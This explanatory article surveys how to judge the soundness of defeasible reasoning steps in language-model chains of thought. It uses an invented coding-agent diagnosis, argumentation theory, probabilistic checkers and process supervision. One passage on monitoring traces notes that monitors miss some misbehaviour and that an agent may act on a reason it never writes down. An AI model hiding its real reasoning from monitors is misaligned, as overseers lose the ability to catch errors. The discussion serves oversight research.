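# Checking the soundness of non-deductive steps in chain-of-thought reasoning

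## What is a non-deductive reasoning step?

Chain-of-thought reasoning, also called a reasoning trace, is the text a large language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. A trace consists of steps, and in each step the model moves from some statements, the premises, to a further statement or a decision, the conclusion. David Hitchcock, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, similarly divides an argument into premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. The inference is a separate part because a reader may accept all the premises and the conclusion but deny that the premises give any reason for the conclusion.

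In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if every test in a suite passed and the login test belongs to the suite, then the login test passed. Later evidence can overturn this conclusion only by showing that one of the premises was false. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a set of premises Γ entails a conclusion q, then Γ together with any further premise r also entails q.

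Much good reasoning is not deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning "defeasible" when it is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". The premises support the conclusion, but further information can overturn it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes the two kinds of argument by whether a person can rationally give up the conclusion without also giving up a premise, which is possible only if the argument is defeasible. For example, a traveller who has seen only white swans has reason to think that all swans are white. On meeting a black one in Australia, the traveller must drop that belief, although it is still true that all the earlier swans were white. The traveller's inference was reasonable but its conclusion was false, which cannot happen when a conclusion is deduced from true premises.

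### Kinds of defeasible inference

Inductive inference goes from observed cases or frequencies to a general rule or a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of inferring that Louise speaks both Dutch and French because she is a Flemish college student and 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both. Abductive inference, or inference to the best explanation, goes from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. For example, if two friends had a terrible row but someone has just seen them jogging together, we might infer that they have made up. Causal inference concludes that one thing caused another, or would cause it. Analogical inference concludes that what holds of one case also holds of another with a similar structure. Practical inference goes from goals and beliefs to a decision to act.

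These kinds overlap, and the literature divides them in different ways. A diagnosis, for example, is usually both abductive and causal. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) separates the two in its instructions for sorting tasks by type of reasoning. Causal reasoning there concerns the structure of causal relationships themselves, while abduction is the search for the most plausible explanation. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, some older accounts define induction so broadly that it includes all abduction. The word "defeasible" also has a narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning limits it to inferences from what normally happens and excludes abduction, analogy and induction, though it describes the exclusion as partly artificial. Pollock uses the word more broadly, to include induction and even perception.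 The broad sense is the useful one for reading a model's trace, because new information can overturn a step of any of these kinds.

### A coding agent's trace

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands and editing files. Imagine one that looks after a piece of software. A test, meaning a short program that checks whether the software behaves as it should, passed yesterday and fails today. Overnight an automatic update replaced version 4.1 of a library, a package of ready-made code on which the software depends, with a newer version. The agent's trace contains three steps:

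1. The library upgrade happened overnight, so the upgrade broke the test.
2. The library's maintainer says that version 4.1 is stable, so 4.1 is safe.
3. The team needs a release tonight, and going back to 4.1 would give it one, so go back to 4.1.

In step 1, the agent reaches a causal conclusion by abduction. In step 2, it trusts what a source says. Some philosophers consider this abduction too. Jonathan Adler, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that the best explanation of an informant's saying something is normally that the informant believes it on responsible grounds. Step 3 is practical and depends on the other two, because going back to 4.1 will produce a release only if the upgrade was what prevented one.

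This case is invented, but real agents show the same pattern. *Failure as a Process* (2026) classifies the root causes of 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. One of these causes is the "false premise", where an agent acts on an unverified assumption about its task or environment. The reasoning that follows stays internally consistent but moves further from the right course. An agent that has decided the upgrade is the cause could go wrong in this way, with steps 2 and 3 fully consistent with step 1.

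Abduction is prone to this sort of error. In its textbook form, the reasoner takes the candidate explanations H₁ to Hₙ of some evidence and infers whichever explains it best. If the true explanation is not among the candidates, the reasoner picks what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". The agent in the example has considered only one candidate. *RoboDx* (2026) tested fault-finding in robot software. Agents could not see the code, but took measurements up to a fixed limit and then named a cause from a catalogue. Anthropic's model Opus named the right cause on 32 of 44 tasks with a single fault. On tasks with two faults, it named both in only 10 of 50 and only one in another 16. The instructions did not mention that a cause might comprise two faults, so part of the drop may reflect a preference for simple answers. Still, a reference procedure that chose its measurements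 at random, and had a simulator's output for every hypothesis, was right on 47 of the 50.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

We then discover that the build server, the machine that runs the tests, had a full disk, and that the test also fails on version 4.1.

The full disk and the failure on 4.1 are both defeaters, pieces of information that overturn a defeasible step. A full disk can make a test fail whichever version of the library is installed, so once the agent knows about the disk, the timing of the upgrade is no longer much evidence that the upgrade broke the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several similar faults, including stale test data and mismatched permissions, that can make a correct action look defective. The full disk weakens the link between premises and conclusion, but it is not evidence that the upgrade was harmless. Pollock calls this kind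 of information an undercutting defeater. The failure on 4.1 is a reason to believe that the upgrade did not break the test, because the test fails without it. A reason for the opposite conclusion is called a rebutting defeater.

Pollock illustrates the difference with the swans. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, which rebuts the traveller's generalisation. Then Simon, whom the traveller trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert may be right by accident, but the traveller can no longer rely on his report. The traveller's original argument therefore stands again.

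Defeaters can therefore be defeated themselves. In the build server example, suppose the agent ran the test on 4.1 while the disk was still full. The full disk undercuts the rebuttal too, because the test might have failed on any version. Step 1 does not recover as the traveller's belief did, because the full disk also undercuts Step 1. The agent has no good reason either way until someone clears the disk and runs the test on both versions. The upgrade and the full disk may both be at fault.

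Practical steps have the same two kinds of defeaters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning describes, in its account of Jonathan Dancy's work on reasons for action, how contrary considerations can outweigh a reason and other facts can disable it. A known security hole in 4.1 would weigh against going back to it. News that the team had postponed the release until next week would remove the reason for going back tonight, without counting against 4.1.

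None of this shows that the agent reasoned badly when it wrote step 1, because it did not yet know about the disk. The wrong conclusion alone cannot settle whether it should have looked.

### Why proof checking does not transfer

Deductive steps have good mechanical checks. In a common one, *LogicTrack* (2026) uses a language model to translate the premises into a set of logical formulas Φ and the conclusion into a formula q. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make formulas true, then looks for a situation in which Φ holds and q does not. If there is none, the conclusion follows. Mathematics is well suited to mechanical checking. *ProofGap* (2026) derives 26,116 separate proof obligations, each small enough for a machine to check, from textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis.

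The solver rejects step 1 of the agent's trace because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. The test passed yesterday and fails today, and the upgrade came in between, but something else, such as a full disk, could have caused the failure. The solver rejects step 2 because maintainers can be mistaken, and step 3 because a goal and a means of reaching it do not entail that one should use that means. It would also reject "the moon was full last night, so the moon broke the test", so its verdict is of little use for telling a sensible diagnosis from a silly one.

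One can make a non-deductive step valid by adding the premise it left unstated. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, start from someone who argues that the forecast predicts rain (r), so you should take an umbrella (u). On its own, r does not entail u, but r together with the implicit premise r → u does. Step 1 becomes valid in the same way if one adds "whenever a test passes before an upgrade and fails after it, the upgrade broke it". However, this method can make any argument valid, including the moon argument. As the philosopher Trudy Govier points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, one can join all the stated premises of an argument into a single statement CON, call the conclusion C, and add "if CON, then C". Govier quotes the textbook author Stephen Thomas, who recommends adding premises, as saying that uncertainty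 about the inferences has then been "driven back onto the total set of basic reasons", meaning the premises. Since all the repaired arguments are equally valid, the good ones differ from the bad ones only in how plausible the added premises are.

Adding a premise to make the step deductive can also misrepresent the original reasoning. The added premise about upgrades is false as a universal rule, since a full disk is a counterexample, but the agent may have thought only that an overnight upgrade was the most likely cause. Govier argues that if an argument was not meant to be deductively valid, the falsity of a premise needed to make it valid has no bearing on its merits. Writing exceptions into the rule (unless the disk was full, unless the network was down) does little to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for laws of nature that hold only other things being equal,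 a complete list of exceptions would be unwieldy, and some exceptions have not yet been encountered or imagined.

In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built a checker that translates each step of a reasoning trace into logic. If the earlier statements neither entail nor contradict a step, a language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense, and a solver tests whether the step follows once those premises are added. The researchers tested the checker on rule-based puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

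| Task | Whole traces that pass without added premises | Whole traces that pass with them | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles | 3.3% | 45.2% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 2.9% | 25.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 0.6% | 15.2% | 80.0% |

Almost no traces pass as written. Adding premises lets many more through, though on the biomedical and tax questions most traces with a correct answer still fail. Traces that passed were more likely than average to end in a correct answer, so passing is some evidence of correctness. But the method also relies on a language model to judge whether the added premises are acceptable, and the model accepted the common-sense ones in 84 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove that the translated trace follows from the premises but cannot guarantee that the premises are correct.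 A newer model would probably translate better and propose better premises without removing that limit. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write checkable logic, has a related limit, because a solver can check a formal artifact but cannot decide whether it captures what the reasoner meant.

Formal checks have a smaller role here, but they are still useful for catching contradictions and bad arithmetic and for exposing hidden assumptions so that a person can examine them. In the agent's case, however, deciding whether to accept the added premise means asking whether an overnight upgrade is good evidence of what broke the test, which was the original question about step 1. Validity is also an unreliable guide to which steps people would accept. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an inference that classical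 logic allows but hardly anyone would make. The premise is that two and two do not make five, and the conclusion is that if they do make five, a blue car is standing outside.

### Two uses for a check

A workable check on defeasible steps could serve in training or in oversight. Process supervision is training with feedback on individual steps, not only on the final answer. It often relies on a process reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which this model takes the problem and the steps so far as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. The scores can then guide the training of the reasoning model, provided that someone or something has first labelled steps as good or bad. A reward for the final answer alone would credit the coding agent if the test passed after the return to 4.1, even if it passed only because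 someone had cleared the disk in the meantime.

Monitoring means reading a model's traces and actions to find errors or misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends watching traces for the intent to misbehave, and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. A monitor that could also detect weak steps might stop the agent after step 1 and send it to check the server. Fact-checking would help with part of this task. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) verifies individual claims in the reasoning of coding agents and confirms how they affect the agents' code. But the overnight upgrade really happened, so a monitor that checked only facts would let step 1 through. Monitoring also depends on what the trace contains. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a trace and whether it includes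 all the reasoning needed for the output. It treats faithfulness, the degree to which the trace shows the considerations that actually produced the answer, as a separate matter. An agent might go back to 4.1 for a reason it never wrote down, and then even a perfect check of the three written steps would miss that reason.

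## What could "sound" mean for a non-deductive step?

In logic, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Step 1 of the coding agent's trace, which blames the overnight upgrade for the failed test, is not valid, so evidence about the server could not make it sound in this sense. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other standards, and a step can meet one and fail another. Step 1 is a useful test case for these standards, both when the agent wrote it and after someone found that the build server's disk was full.

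### Entailment by earlier statements

The strictest option is to keep the deductive standard. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give it an exact form. A chain begins with base claims C₁ to Cₙ, which are the information the model starts from, and continues with derived claims Cₙ₊₁ to Cₙ₊ₘ, which the model writes. An entailment model E takes a list of claims and one further claim, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the list entails the further claim. The chain is "hard-sound" if, for every k from 1 to m,

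E((C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁), Cₙ₊ₖ) = 1.

Each derived claim must therefore follow with certainty from everything before it. The definition assumes that the base claims are true and does not cover how to check them.

Recent checkers apply much the same standard. The judge's instructions in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) define soundness as "every inference follows validly from the steps it builds on". *LogicTrack* checks each step while the model is still reasoning, and later steps can use a conclusion as a premise only if it passes.

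Step 1 fails this standard both when the agent writes it and after the discovery of the full disk, even though the discovery badly weakened the step. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) offers a more flexible definition, on which a step is sound relative to a set of inference rules R if its conclusion follows from the premises it cites under some rule in R. If R contains only deductive rules, step 1 still fails. If R also contains "when a test fails right after a change, conclude that the change broke it", step 1 passes, and it still passes once the disk turns out to be full, because the premises it cites are the same. So the definition leaves open whether such a rule belongs in R and when it stops applying, which is what we most need to know about step 1.

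### Probabilistic support

You et al. consider hard soundness too rigid for most traces and propose a graded version. In their example, Sarah has put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk as the sun was setting. An entailment model might give 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run.

A graded standard has to deal with claims that rest on other uncertain claims. The researchers' method, called ARES, does this by repeated sampling:

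1. Draw a random set of base claims, including each one with a probability fixed in advance.
2. Use the entailment model to score how strongly this set supports the first derived claim.
3. Add that claim to the set with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Do the same for each later claim in turn.
5. Run the whole procedure N times and average the scores for each claim.

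The average estimates a quantity τₖ, the support for the k-th derived claim across all the ways of keeping or dropping the claims before it:

τₖ = Σ_α Pr[α] · E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ)

Here α is one way of keeping or dropping the earlier claims, and C(α) is the set of claims kept. The number of combinations doubles with every added claim, so the method samples them.

We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the coding agent. Suppose step 1 scores 0.7. Step 3, the decision to go back to version 4.1, scores 0.9 if step 1 is in the set and 0.1 if it is not. Leaving step 2 aside, the score for step 3 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If we add the full disk to the base claims, step 1 might fall to 0.3, which would lower step 3 to 0.34. Under the graded standard, unlike under entailment, the discovery lowers the scores of both the diagnosis and the decision that depended on it.

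Multiplying the scores gives the probability that all the steps are right if the steps go wrong independently of one another, but often they do not. For three steps at 0.9 each, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Imagine 100 traces in which each of the three steps is wrong ten times. If one hidden fault, such as a full disk, spoils all three steps in the same ten traces, then all three are right in 90. If no two errors ever fall in the same trace, all three are right in only 70. The individual scores are therefore compatible with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Pollock notes that, for any two statements P and Q, the probability that both are true can lie anywhere between prob(P) + prob(Q) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two probabilities. Multiplication needs no independence assumption if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the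 earlier ones are, but a judge who scores steps in isolation does not supply those probabilities.

ARES has a statistical guarantee that, if N is at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²), every estimate is within ε of the true τₖ with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten derived claims, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that means 265 samples per claim. The guarantee covers only sampling error. The estimates are likely to be close to what the same entailment model would give with unlimited samples, but the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the model's entailment judgments. In the graded version of the experiments, the entailment model was a language model that chose one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. They converted "very likely" into 1.0, which means certainty in the definition of hard soundness, so a chain of fifty very likely steps could get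 a perfect score.

The researchers tested ARES as an error detector, marking a claim as unsound when its score fell below a threshold. The methods they compared it with included a judge that read the whole chain at once and one that checked each claim against all the earlier ones, including unsound ones. Two of the test sets, PRMBench and DeltaBench, are existing collections of traces with marked errors. The researchers built the other two. ClaimTrees consists of chains of abstract rules, such as "from H3, derive AZ". They deleted one rule from each chain, which makes every claim from that point on unsound. In the recipe set, they removed an ingredient instead. The table gives macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over sound and unsound claims, and has a maximum of 1.

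| Test set | ARES | Check against all earlier claims | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Recipes | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

ARES does best where one error undermines every step after it. In one ClaimTrees chain, a step derived SG from a nonexistent rule, and the next step correctly applied a real rule to SG. The check against all earlier claims gave the second step the highest possible score, while ARES gave it zero. On chains of 50 steps, a version of ARES that kept all the base claims still scored 0.89, against 0.34 for the check against earlier claims and 0.39 for the whole-chain judge. On the existing collections, where errors spread less, ARES had little or no advantage over the better of these two methods. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored highest only on ClaimTrees.

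These results are good evidence for dropping doubtful claims before judging later ones. They are much weaker evidence about diagnoses like step 1, because the right verdict in ClaimTrees and the recipes is deductive and depends on whether a rule or ingredient is present. Whether 0.7 is the right score for blaming the upgrade depends entirely on the entailment model, and You and colleagues acknowledge that ARES can improve only on models that already judge entailment correctly.

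### Presumption and counterargument

We can also ask whether a step has survived the challenges to it, without putting a number on its support. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, describe everyday patterns of argument as creating a presumption. Someone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion for now, and it falls to anyone who disagrees to object. The conclusion then stands until someone asks a relevant question that the arguer cannot answer. (Lists of such questions, called critical questions, are the subject of the next section.)

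On this standard, step 1 stands when the agent writes it. If someone then asks whether anything else changed on the server overnight, the agent has to answer before it can rely on the conclusion again. If it replies that it knows of no other change, even that perfunctory answer can restore the presumption, according to Godden and Walton, and the questioner must then show that the answer is unsatisfactory. Pointing to the full disk would do that, and step 1 would fall. But a model reasoning alone has no questioner, so a weak step may stand only because nobody asked about it. A checker based on presumption therefore has to supply the questions.

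*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a mathematical account of which arguments to accept when some attack others. It starts from a set of arguments and the attacks between them, which we can draw as a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains an attacker of each of its attackers. Let F(S) be the set of arguments acceptable with respect to S. The grounded extension, which is the most cautious set of arguments to accept, is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until the set stops changing.

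Let A be step 1. Let B be the argument that the disk was full, so the timing of the upgrade is poor evidence. Now suppose that a system log shows that the disk filled up only an hour after the test had failed, and call this argument C. B attacks A, and C attacks B. The calculation goes as follows:

- F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no attackers.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks the only attacker of A.
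- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process stops.

The grounded extension was {A} before anyone knew about the disk, and {B} when they knew about the disk but not the log. It is now {A, C}, and step 1 is acceptable again.

The method also handles the rebutting defeater, the failure on version 4.1, which we can call argument D. We leave out the log here. A and D have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. If they were the only arguments, F(∅) would be empty and a cautious reasoner would accept neither. Dung also defines a less cautious standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together counter every attack on them. A and D alone would give two preferred extensions, {A} and {D}, with no rule for choosing between them. But the agent ran the test on 4.1 while the disk was full, so B attacks both D and A. The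 grounded extension is then {B}, so the agent should accept neither A nor D, which matches the informal analysis.

All of this depends on which arguments and attacks go into the graph. Dung writes that "no special attention is paid to the internal structure of the arguments", so the argument that the full moon broke the test belongs to the grounded extension until someone supplies an attack on it. The basic graphs also do not record how strong an argument is. In Pollock's example, two people come in from outside, and one reports rain while the other denies it. If the first is much more reliable, we should believe the first, but in the graph the two arguments attack each other, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither. One could delete the weaker attack, but would first have to judge which one is weaker.

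### Cogency

In informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, an argument is cogent if its premises are rationally acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Godden and Walton credit this test to Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, and note that Trudy Govier has a close variant with "good grounds" in place of sufficiency. Some versions also require that there be no known better reasons for an opposite conclusion, a condition that Godden and Walton treat as part of sufficiency.

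The moon argument has a true premise but fails on relevance. Step 1 passes both tests, because the logs confirm its premises and a change to the software is relevant to a failure of the software. Sufficiency is harder to judge. The agent considered only one explanation, so even before anyone knew about the disk, a strict assessor might have rejected step 1, while a lenient one might have accepted it as a working diagnosis. After the discovery about the disk, the premises are still acceptable but no longer sufficient.

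This is more informative than a single score. If an agent's premises are insufficient, it should look for more evidence, and if they are unacceptable, it should reread the log. But the standard is vague. Šuster (2018), in *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, calls cogency "a loose evaluative concept" that covers all the qualities of a well-reasoned argument. Blair, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, reviews thirty years of research and criticism and concludes that the criteria still have a place, but "in much-modified roles". Two careful assessors could agree about everything on the server and still disagree about whether step 1 is cogent, because the definition doesn't specify how much support is enough.

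### Reliability

We could avoid some of this vagueness by counting how often inferences like step 1 turn out to be right. This is the idea behind reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. He leaves the required proportion vague, but it must be well above half. Inference needs its own rule because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. A belief reached by inference is justified if the premises were justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions.

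To apply this to step 1, we might check the server's history and find that an overnight upgrade caused 80 of the 100 morning failures that followed one. Step 1 would then be a good inference even if it was wrong this time. But the success rate depends on how we describe the inference. We could describe step 1 as inferring a cause from timing, more narrowly as attributing a test failure to a library upgrade, or more narrowly still as doing so on a server with a full disk. Each description may have a different success rate, and one detailed enough to fit only this case has a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It affects the verdict here because the disk may already have been full when the agent wrote step 1. If the description should include the full disk, the step was unreliable from the start, although the agent did not know it. Otherwise, finding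 the disk full does not change the step's success rate.

Reliability can also conflict with our judgement of the reasoning. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, although it comes from a reliable process. Similarly, an agent might always name the right cause but never give a reason. It would score well if we counted correct outcomes, but its trace would contain no premises we could examine to judge whether its reasoning was cogent.

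In the opposite case, a demon gives people false perceptions exactly like our true ones. Their perception is unreliable, but their beliefs seem as well justified as ours. An agent that reasons carefully from falsified logs is in a similar position. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls approved-list reliabilism, is that people keep mental lists of processes with good and bad records in the actual world, and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Perception is on the good list and clairvoyance resembles things on the bad one, which explains our reactions to both cases. However, this is a theory of how people attribute justification. Applied to traces, it would predict which steps human labellers will accept, and they might accept a familiar-looking inference that often fails.

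### Where probability and defeat disagree

A highly probable conclusion can still be defeated. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, the probability that a particular ticket will lose is 0.999999, so "this ticket will lose" would pass almost any threshold for probabilistic support. But the same argument applies to every ticket, and the million conclusions together contradict the premise that one ticket will win. Pollock concludes that these arguments defeat one another, so we may believe that each ticket is very unlikely to win, but not that it will lose.

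The two standards also differ on long arguments. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.37. Pollock imagines a pollster who records the answers of 100 people and reports that 79 of them preferred product A. If she is 99 per cent sure of each record, and justification works like probability, she is not justified in her report. Pollock thinks this is absurd and concludes that justification does not work like probability. The philosopher Henry Kyburg accepted the consequence, holding that it is a fallacy to combine well-supported statements without calculating the probability of the result.

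Their disagreement matters for checking long traces. Suppose a trace has 100 independent steps, each with a 0.99 chance of being right and no known defeater. A checker that looks for defeaters will pass every step, and the trace as a whole. One that estimates the probability of a mistake anywhere in the trace will find that there is probably at least one. Both results are useful, but a developer deciding whether to trust the final answer needs to know which check a "sound" verdict came from.

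### What a label leaves out

Process supervision requires labels on steps. The label "correct" can be permanent for a deductive step, because deduction is monotonic, meaning that new premises can't invalidate a valid step. Step 1 isn't deductive, so its label is incomplete unless it also records what evidence the labeler had, when they judged the step and for what purpose.

Godden and Walton point out that the evaluation of a defeasible argument can be closed only "in relation to some specified body of information". Two labellers who apply the same standard can therefore disagree about step 1. One sees only what the agent saw and accepts the step as a working diagnosis, while the other has read the report on the full disk and marks it wrong. Each is right given the evidence they have. Training on the "wrong" label would penalise the agent for something it did not know, but training on the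 "accept" label might reward it for failing to run a simple command that would have revealed the problem. To choose between the labels, we have to consider what the agent had already read and decide what else it should have checked.

The verdict can change even if no new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent had already read a warning about the disk in a long log but had not connected it with the failed test. More thought about the same information would then have overturned step 1. Pollock calls a conclusion justified if it is undefeated by the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would remain undefeated after all the reasoning that the same starting information allows. Warrant would be a more stable label, but no general procedure can establish it. To be sure that a conclusion P is undefeated, a reasoner would have to confirm, among other things, that logic alone does not prove P false,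 and Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can confirm this in every case where it is true. An agent that has to act must therefore rely on the reasoning it has done so far.

Premises also go out of date. Pollock gives the probability that a state of affairs that holds now will hold after Δt moments as ½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½, where ρ is the probability that it persists from one moment to the next. The formula assumes that changes are independent and equally likely in either direction. Suppose the agent knows that the disk had free space 30 days ago, and that this has a 99 per cent chance of remaining true from one day to the next. The probability of free space today is then about 77 per cent, so a label that marked this premise as true last month may be wrong now.

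Finally, labelling a step "correct" or "incorrect" requires a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on what is at stake. Godden and Walton hold that choosing a standard for a particular occasion itself needs justification, partly on practical grounds. Suppose that going back to version 4.1 saves a hours if the upgrade was to blame and wastes b hours if it was not. Going back is worthwhile if the probability that the upgrade was to blame is greater than b/(a + b). If a and b are both one hour, the threshold is 0.5, so a diagnosis with a probability of 0.7 is good enough. If b is nine hours instead, the threshold is 0.9, so a probability of 0.7 is too low.

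One could object that the stakes affect only the decision in step 3, and that the evidence for step 1 is equally strong in both cases. This is a good reason to record the strength of the evidence separately from whether it is enough. A fuller label for step 1 might be "probability 0.7 given this morning's test and update logs, before checking the disk; enough to investigate the upgrade, but not to reverse it if a mistake would mean losing a day's work".

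## How do argumentation schemes and critical questions work?

A checker that judges defeasible steps by rules needs reasonable rules and the conditions under which each one stops applying. Argumentation schemes are an attempt to supply both. Each scheme describes a common pattern of everyday argument, such as relying on an expert, by listing its typical premises and conclusion. Its critical questions cover the usual ways such arguments go wrong.

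*Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) describes a two-stage method in which the assessor identifies an argument's scheme, then asks the critical questions to judge the argument by the standard for its kind. Fitting a scheme gives the conclusion only initial support. An argument may do well on some questions and badly on others, so the verdict can range from very good to very bad.

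### From Aristotle's topics to Walton's compendium

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007), Gordon, Prakken and Walton trace schemes back to Aristotle's topics, which were general patterns for inventing and evaluating arguments. Cicero, Boethius and several medieval logicians drew up their own lists. Godden and Walton trace the modern work from Aristotle through Arthur Hastings, who wrote on the subject in the early 1960s, to the philosopher Douglas Walton. According to *Argument schemes*, Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Tjark Kruiger introduced schemes and critical questions in 1978 as part of a procedure for testing claims in discussion.

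Walton came to schemes from the study of fallacies. Logic textbooks traditionally listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, because an authority can be wrong. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Argumentation Schemes in AI and Law* that we learned most of what we know from people we took to be authorities, and that we are often right to believe them. Walton's critical questions are meant to separate the good uses of an argument pattern like this from the bad ones.

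Walton's 1996 book, *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning*, has about 25 schemes. The standard collection is now *Argumentation Schemes*, which he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes in the 2008 book's compendium. Walton built up the list by collecting arguments that people actually use and abstracting a pattern from each group of similar ones. Other theorists use much broader categories. Van Eemeren's school recognises only three schemes, based on signs, comparisons and causes. Godden and Walton think such lists can coexist, since the right way to classify arguments depends on what the classification is for.

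### The argument from expert opinion

A scheme is more general than a particular argument but less general than a logical form. The form "if p then q; p; therefore q" contains only logical words and letters, so it applies to any subject. A scheme keeps some words with content. In the argument from expert opinion, these are "expert" and "asserts":

- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject S, and the proposition A belongs to S.
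- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

*Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) uses an earlier version, in which the conclusion is only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true". That wording better reflects how much the argument can establish.

Step 2 of the coding agent's trace fits this pattern. The agent argued that version 4.1 of the library is safe because its maintainer says it is stable. E is the maintainer, S is the library, and A is the claim that 4.1 is safe, which we can take to mean that the team can run it without serious faults or security holes. Steps 1 and 3 need causal and practical schemes. The expert-opinion scheme has six critical questions.

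| Critical question | What it asks about the maintainer's note | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source? | How well does this person know the library? | A history of writing and reviewing its code |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Does knowing the library include knowing about its security? | Past work on security problems in the library |
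| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | Does "stable" imply "safe"? | The full note, and the project's definition of "stable" |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source? | Is the maintainer honest and careful about releases? | Earlier notes, compared with faults that users found later |
| Consistency: is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other developers or security researchers report problems with 4.1? | Bug reports and security warnings |
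| Backup evidence: is E's assertion based on evidence? | Did the maintainer test 4.1? | Published test results |

The inference is weakest on the opinion question. The minor premise requires the maintainer to have asserted that 4.1 is safe, but the maintainer called it stable, and the agent replaced "stable" with "safe" without comment. Developers usually call a release stable when it is ready for general use and no longer a trial version, and such a release can still have a security hole.

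Even deciding that step 2 belongs to this scheme takes some interpretation. Walton and Gordon give the example of a medical examiner who says that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. The argument never mentions a field of expertise, so a reader has to decide whether the relevant one is medicine, forensic medicine or something narrower. The answer to the field question in the agent's case depends on a similar choice, because the maintainer is certainly an expert on the library but perhaps not on security.

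### What a question does to the argument

The six questions concern different parts of the argument. The field and opinion questions are about the stated premises. If the maintainer knows nothing about security, or never said anything that implies 4.1 is safe, the argument lacks a premise it needs. The computer scientist Bart Verheij concluded that such questions are redundant, because anyone who uses an argument should check its premises anyway.

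Other questions bring out implicit premises. Walton and Gordon observe that anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert has some evidence. The scheme doesn't list this premise, but the backup evidence question makes it explicit. The trustworthiness question checks for an undercutting defeater, such as evidence that the maintainer calls every release stable without testing it.

The consistency question can produce a rebutting defeater, such as a security researcher's report of a hole in 4.1. Godden and Walton note that contrary testimony can support the opposite conclusion and, at the same time, cast doubt on the expert it contradicts.

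### Who has to bring the evidence?

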